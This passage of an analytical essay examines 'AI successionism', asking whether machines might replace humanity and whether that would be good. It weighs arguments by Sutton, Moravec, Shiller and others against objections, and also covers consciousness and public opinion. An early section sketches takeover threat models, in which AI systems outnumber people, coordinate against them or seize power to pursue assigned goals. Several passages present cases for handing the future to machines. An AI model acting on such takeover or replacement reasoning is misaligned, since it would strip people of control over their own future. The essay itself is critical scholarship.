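Human owners' share of wealth might also shrink over time. Suppose people spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year, while companies run entirely by AI reinvest everything and earn the same return. After 50 years, the ratio of the people's wealth to the companies' would have fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value. People might still be richer than ever, since the whole economy would have grown, but they would own too little of it to control it. This could happen only if the law let companies exist without human owners, or if the owners never took money out. Property rights therefore protect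 people, but only while courts and police enforce them for people's benefit.

### Seizing power and merging

AI systems could also take power deliberately. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that they needn't be much more intelligent than people to do this, because they could come to outnumber us and control more resources, and might then coordinate against us. They would still need goals that gave them a reason to try. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, says current systems pursue only goals assigned from outside, whereas organisms act to maintain and reproduce themselves. He thinks the nearer danger is software that starts to act like an organism, even if it isn't especially intelligent. But a system might also try to take power to achieve a goal someone gave it. Until machines are self-sufficient, AI rulers would have to keep many people alive and working,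 which would give those people a chance to resist.

People might instead choose to join the machines, by adding computers to their brains or replacing their bodies part by part, as Bernal imagined. *The Next Evolution* notes that Butler, too, once wrote hopefully of people and machines evolving together. Merging would be the gentlest way for machine intelligence to replace biological intelligence, and it might happen without anyone noticing when. But it may not protect people from competition. Teams of a person and a chess program once beat programs playing alone, but the person no longer adds anything. If the same happened in other work, the biological part of a merged mind would slow it down, and people who had merged to keep up would have to replace more and more of themselves.

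## Would it be bad if machines replaced humanity?

If people and machines merged slowly, observers could disagree about whether humanity had died out or matured. A prediction that machines will replace humanity doesn't show that they should, but several writers infer the second from the first without giving a separate reason.

### From prediction to approval

The computer scientist Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from trial, error and reward. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable:

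1. No government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

His conclusion covers people enhanced with AI as well as machines. The first step is weaker than it looks, because governments that disagree on many other issues still phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. But even if all four steps are right, they concern only what will happen. Patel accepted all four and still wanted to know what kind of successors we would get.

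The abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk by Sutton (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. But an outcome can be inevitable without being good. In a billion years or so the Sun will make the Earth too hot for life, and that is no reason to look forward to it. Inevitability even weakens the case for hurrying, since the outcome will happen anyway. The word "development" makes the sentence persuasive because it suggests that the universe is getting better, which is the point in dispute. According to *Experience beats knowledge*, an NUS report of a lecture in Singapore, Sutton also called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

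*The Silicon Man*, an essay in the American magazine Arena, uses the idea of purpose to argue in favor of machines replacing humanity. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, though nobody designed it. If building superintelligence turns out to be the most important thing humans ever do, it might be what we are for in the same sense, and so the meaning of human life. The essay includes a good objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, we would know our purpose, but hardly anyone would find it meaningful. The essay therefore adds that a meaning of life must also be good, and the size of our effect on the universe can't show that it is.

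Elon Musk has repeatedly compared humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but in April 2025 he wrote that this increasingly appeared to be our role. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, took the post as approval of replacing people. Musk gave no argument, and he didn't say in the post whether people would survive.

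### The case for welcoming successors

Moravec gave the best-known case for welcoming the replacement in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit genes, but also a culture of language, skills and knowledge, which changes much faster. Moravec expected machines to carry on this culture without help from human bodies. He compared the change to the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life, in which the first replicators were clay crystals. The crystals used carbon compounds to help them copy themselves, until the compounds could copy themselves without the clay and displaced it. In Moravec's view, machines would be the children of our minds, and we could take pride in them. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

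Moravec also described how individual people might become machines. A robot surgeon would scan a patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each layer with a computer simulation and removing the tissue, while the patient stayed awake and checked that nothing felt different. He thought a person is a pattern of activity that could continue in another material. If he was right, some of the machines that replaced humanity would be people who once had biological brains.

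Sutton is more interested in the universe as a whole. He told Patel that it has passed through four stages: dust, stars, life and now designed entities. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, and parents produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Machines that design other machines would understand intelligence, and so could change themselves in new ways and at different speeds. He thinks they may not replicate at all, since each could design something new, though they would still need an industry able to replace its own equipment. Sutton also thinks humanity's record is poor, and he warns against feeling entitled to always get our way because we were here first.

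Patel answered that being open to change doesn't mean accepting every change. A Russian in the early 1900s could reasonably have wanted the tsar gone and still have asked what the Bolsheviks were planning.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research company Emerj, would not welcome just any machine as humanity's replacement, and when Robert Wright (2026) interviewed him in January, they discussed forms of succession to avoid. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his description of a "worthy successor", which would be more capable, more intelligent and better at surviving than the whole human race, and "(subsequently)" worth more morally. "Subsequently" implies that the greater moral worth follows from these abilities. That needs an argument, because we don't usually think that clever or long-lived people matter more than others.

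### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, makes a more careful case. It has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human defects, so that artificial creatures live much better lives than ours.
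3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would do more good if they supported artificial creatures.
4. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. When we can make the lives of later generations much better without giving up much ourselves, we ought to do it, even if this changes who will exist.

Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rejects force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether this is a duty or only "the good and decent thing for us to do".

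Most of Shiller's reasoning supports the fifth premise. Suppose a country keeps burning coal because cleaner power costs more. Over a century, the policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so almost everyone born later owes their existence to it. None of them can complain that the coal made them worse off, because with another policy they would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong, which suggests that we care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller then argues that if we have a reason not to make future lives worse, it is hard to see why we wouldn't have a similar reason to make them better.

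Many people will answer that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, so we could hardly act unless benefits could outweigh harms. This is a good reason to count the benefits, but it doesn't show that they count as much as the harms, and his conclusion would require an unusually large sacrifice.

The third premise depends on people and machines competing for one planet. If machines could build in space, keeping people would take very little of their resources. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need about one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. Someone who wants to maximize well-being could still object that this fraction would support many machine minds. But Shiller himself would allow a "token number" of humans to remain for the sake of diversity, and ten billion might qualify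 on the scale of the solar system.

Shiller also answers the objection that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. He says it would be remarkable luck if we already had exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures whatever difficulties were good for them. Another suggestion is to improve humans instead, but he replies that bodies are hard to fix because nobody designed them for repair. Both replies are reasonable if his first two premises are true, but those premises assume that designers would have extraordinary control over minds that nobody yet knows how to make.

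In a footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that we should eliminate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much and artificial creatures could use the resources better. He accepts that readers who find this absurd may treat his argument as a reason to doubt one of its premises. He suggests they might argue that nobody can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, that humans have a value nothing else can replace, or that we owe future generations very little, though he considers this last view extreme.

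### What people would lose

People alive today have moral claims that don't depend on how good their successors would be. Killing someone to make room for two happier people is murder, even if those people are machines. Shiller agrees, which is why his argument depends on extinction being painless. But even a peaceful extinction might greatly harm the living. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world where people had become infertile, so that humanity would end when the last of them died of old age. Nobody would die early, yet he thought many would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, because much of the point of such projects lies in what happens after the people working on them die.

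In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher uses the same idea to argue in favour of machines. He calls the human-like lives that continue after our deaths a "collective afterlife", and argues that artificial offspring could provide one and so make our lives more meaningful. This could reassure people in Scheffler's infertile world, but only if they cared about the machines enough to see them as continuing something of humanity. His argument supports creating artificial offspring, but gives no reason to stop having biological children.

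Many people also value humanity's continuation. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, wouldn't exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier girl. Shiller regards attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Larry Page, a Google co-founder, similarly accused Musk of "speciesism".

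The comparison with racism holds for how we should treat conscious machines that already exist. If they can suffer, ignoring their suffering because they run on silicon would be prejudice. But unlike racism, which has victims, choosing to have human children instead of building machines wrongs no machine, because the machines that nobody builds don't exist.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that nothing is valuable unless it is valuable to someone. This counts against Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe, since it makes no difference to the universe whether it contains designers or only dust. The objection is less of a problem for Shiller, because the lives of his artificial creatures would be good for the creatures themselves.

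Successors might also pursue something worthless. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to fill the galaxy with paperclips. Patel similarly argued that if we learned the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power, even though they would be our own descendants.

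One response is that better reasoners would find better values. Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for giving decisions to AI systems that revise their values through careful philosophy, on the grounds that fixing today's human values would probably miss almost all the value the future could have. This would support a gradual handover to systems whose reasoning people could follow, but it depends on such reasoning leading to good values. A machine that started out valuing paperclips might reflect for a long time and only come to value them more consistently.

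Bostrom's book also describes a future in which nobody is left to benefit from progress. Digital minds compete for work, and their owners remove unprofitable traits, such as play or affection. If productive work doesn't require consciousness, competition might remove that too. The result would be a rich and inventive civilisation with no conscious beings in it, which Bostrom compares to "a Disneyland without children". George Eliot had imagined something similar in 1879, but Bostrom adds an explanation of how competition could bring it about.

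### Why consciousness decides so much

In this debate, being conscious means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. Whether machines are conscious affects the value of the future more if they replace people than if people live alongside them.

| | Machines are conscious | Machines are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| People live on | Both can live well or badly, and each may mistreat the other | People can still benefit from what the machines do |
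| People die out | The value of the future depends on how well the machines live | Nobody benefits, however much the machines achieve |

Most arguments for welcoming machine successors depend on the machines being conscious, but consciousness wouldn't be enough to make succession good, since conscious machines could be miserable or cruel. Rees makes consciousness a condition for stepping aside in an interview with Faggella, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Even that condition is lenient, because we don't normally expect conscious beings to step aside for others who are also conscious.

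Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what its parts do, whatever they are made of. David Chalmers gave a strong argument for extending this to consciousness in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. You behave the same throughout, and still say that you see red and taste coffee. If the finished silicon brain had no experiences, then either your experiences vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, although one neuron hardly matters, or they slowly faded while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that the silicon brain would be conscious.

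Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who links consciousness to life, doubts that anyone could replace neurons with chips. Besides passing on signals, neurons burn fuel, clear away waste and respond to chemicals around them, and these activities affect when they fire. A chip that did all of this might have to be very like a living cell. In Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, and we experience this regulation as feelings such as hunger or fear. A computer can simulate such a body without having one to keep alive.

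Seth's reply considerably weakens Chalmers's argument, because the argument needs chips that respond exactly as neurons would. But the reply doesn't show that burning fuel or clearing waste contributes to experience, and these processes may be as irrelevant as a neuron's colour. A functionalist would also answer that some simulations actually do what they simulate, since a simulated calculator really adds.

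Even if functionalism is true, existing AI systems may not be conscious. Chalmers imagined a perfect replacement for a human brain, but a language model is organised very differently from a brain. Functionalism allows for conscious machines, but we can't tell from it which machines are conscious. Shiller admits in a footnote that it is debatable whether artificial creatures that act like us would also experience things as we do.

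Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Behaviour is unreliable evidence because developers train language models on human descriptions of experience, which a model could reproduce whether or not it felt anything. Seth, Block and Tononi think AI may never be conscious, while Hinton believes it already is. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts early in 2025 about computers capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that such computers are possible in principle. In PRISM's podcast *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola's interviewer puts the survey's estimate that anyone will build them at 73 per cent. The sample was small and included specialists in digital minds, who may be more likely than other scientists to expect such computers.

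Caviola expected most people to find these estimates even more surprising than he did. In his research, people tended to deny that even a perfect computer copy of a human brain would be conscious. He says that we may cause suffering on an enormous scale if we fail to recognise conscious machines, but that we may also sacrifice human interests if we attribute consciousness to programs that feel nothing.

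Replacing humanity would make the second mistake permanent. If people died out when they were 90 per cent sure that their successors were conscious, there would still be a one in ten chance that they had left everything to machines with no experiences. Keeping a human population would avoid this outcome and would cost very little in a large enough economy. But it would not prevent the first mistake, and people who stayed in control of conscious machines would have many more opportunities to make it.

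### Are machines our children?

Comparing machines to children makes succession sound natural, since every generation gives way to the next. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them. But if it is simply a choice, calling them offspring can't also be a reason to celebrate them, because the comparison would have to rest on real similarities between AI systems and children.

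Parents pass on genes, an upbringing and a culture. Machines receive no genes, but they get much of the culture. *The Silicon Man* points out that today's models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including novels, textbooks and casual posts, so they are less alien than earlier theorists expected. This supports Moravec's prediction, made before anyone trained such models. But knowing a culture is different from caring about it. Human children are usually born with a capacity for affection and fear that their parents share, and upbringing builds on it. A model could write well about grief without having any feelings for an upbringing to build on.

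Patel thinks upbringing is still the most useful part of the comparison. Good parents try to raise children who will be honest and refuse to do harm, without planning for one to become a president and another a chief executive. He suggests the same aim for AI. When Sutton asked whether there are universal values we can all agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that people can still give their children a good education. It would be unwise, though, to hand control to AI early on, without knowing whether it had learned what it was taught.

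Creating machines to replace humanity also differs from having children in who consents. Neither a child nor a machine can consent to being created, but parents normally choose to have children and bring them up themselves. With AI, a few companies would make the choice, and everyone else would have to live with the results. In a podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, a guest similarly argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may shape decisions affecting all of civilisation.

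Finally, parents die of old age, not from having children. The two generations usually spend decades together first, and the family goes on. Shiller's proposal is more like a family agreeing to have no more children and leaving everything to a school. That might be generous, but the school would not be the family's next generation. Sutton might answer that we define our family too narrowly. Even so, we could accept machines into the family without having them replace humans.

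### Consent, coexistence and force

Both Shiller and Sutton want succession to be voluntary. Sutton suggested to Patel that people should choose any such change rather than have it imposed on them. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that at the 2025 Upper Bound conference in Edmonton, he also argued for "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Such cooperation needs two parties, so it fits coexistence better than replacement.

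Voluntary extinction would be very hard to achieve, because nearly everyone would have to agree to it and go on agreeing for generations. Suppose 99 per cent of eight billion people had no children, while the other 80 million had three per couple and their descendants did the same. Their numbers would grow by half in each generation, and after about eleven and a half generations, or 350 years, there would be eight billion people again. Shiller says that nobody should be barred from having natural children, so under his proposal humans and machines would probably coexist.

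Machines could also replace humanity without either force or real consent. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and Douglas describe, each manager and customer would choose freely, but nobody would choose the result. Someone who can no longer earn a living and accepts an offer to become a machine hasn't chosen in the way Moravec's patient does.

Coexistence could also take several forms. People might live comfortably while machines made all the important decisions, as in Bernal's human zoo, or they might keep control and use machines as advisers. In an interview with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes handing the future to a civilisation that has grown wiser with the help of AI, rather than to today's humans or a single superior machine. One advantage is that people could change their minds along the way, which they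 could not do if humanity had died out.

None of these writers defends forced replacement. People defending themselves against it wouldn't need to prove that their lives were better than the machines', just as a homeowner doesn't need to prove to a burglar that they make better use of their belongings.

### How many people want this?

Few people seem to openly support replacing humanity, but some influential people's views are unclear. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for some time before answering yes, then said he wanted technology to transform people far more deeply than it does now. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the exchange and compares Thiel's vision to twentieth-century eugenics. The comparison is stronger if someone forces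 the change on others than if adults choose it for themselves.

In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore describes some figures as fairly comfortable with the idea that machines might replace or wipe out humanity. The title overstates this by saying they hope for it. Landymore is discussing a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

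Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has publicly taken the other side. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. But in 2017 he wrote that humans could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and fade away or find a way to merge with it. The two statements are consistent if a merged person is still a person. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, sees a problem with this, because many people in the industry who reject replacement by machines still want transformed versions of themselves to take over from our biological species. Bernal's human zoo shows why people who preferred to stay as they are might see little difference between being replaced by machines and being replaced by transformed humans.

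The general public looks much more cautious, though the evidence is indirect. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But 65.9 per cent also agreed that it will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, which means many people believe both. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in August 2026. None of these questions was about machines replacing humanity, and people can want strict regulation for many other reasons, such as fraud or unemployment.

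In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Participants thought humanity needs to prevent it, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left enough survivors to recover. They may have been thinking mainly of the people who would die. If so, it is hard to guess how they would judge a peaceful replacement by machines in which nobody died early.

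Each side also offers a psychological explanation for the other's beliefs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the spread of successionist views partly to the discomfort of people who build a technology they think might end humanity, and who can feel like heroes if they believe the successors are better than us. Shiller expects creatures attached to their own existence to resist his conclusion whatever its merits. Both explanations are plausible, and they could give people on either side a reason to check their own reasoning more carefully. But neither explanation helps establish whether machines can be conscious or whether Shiller's premises are true.
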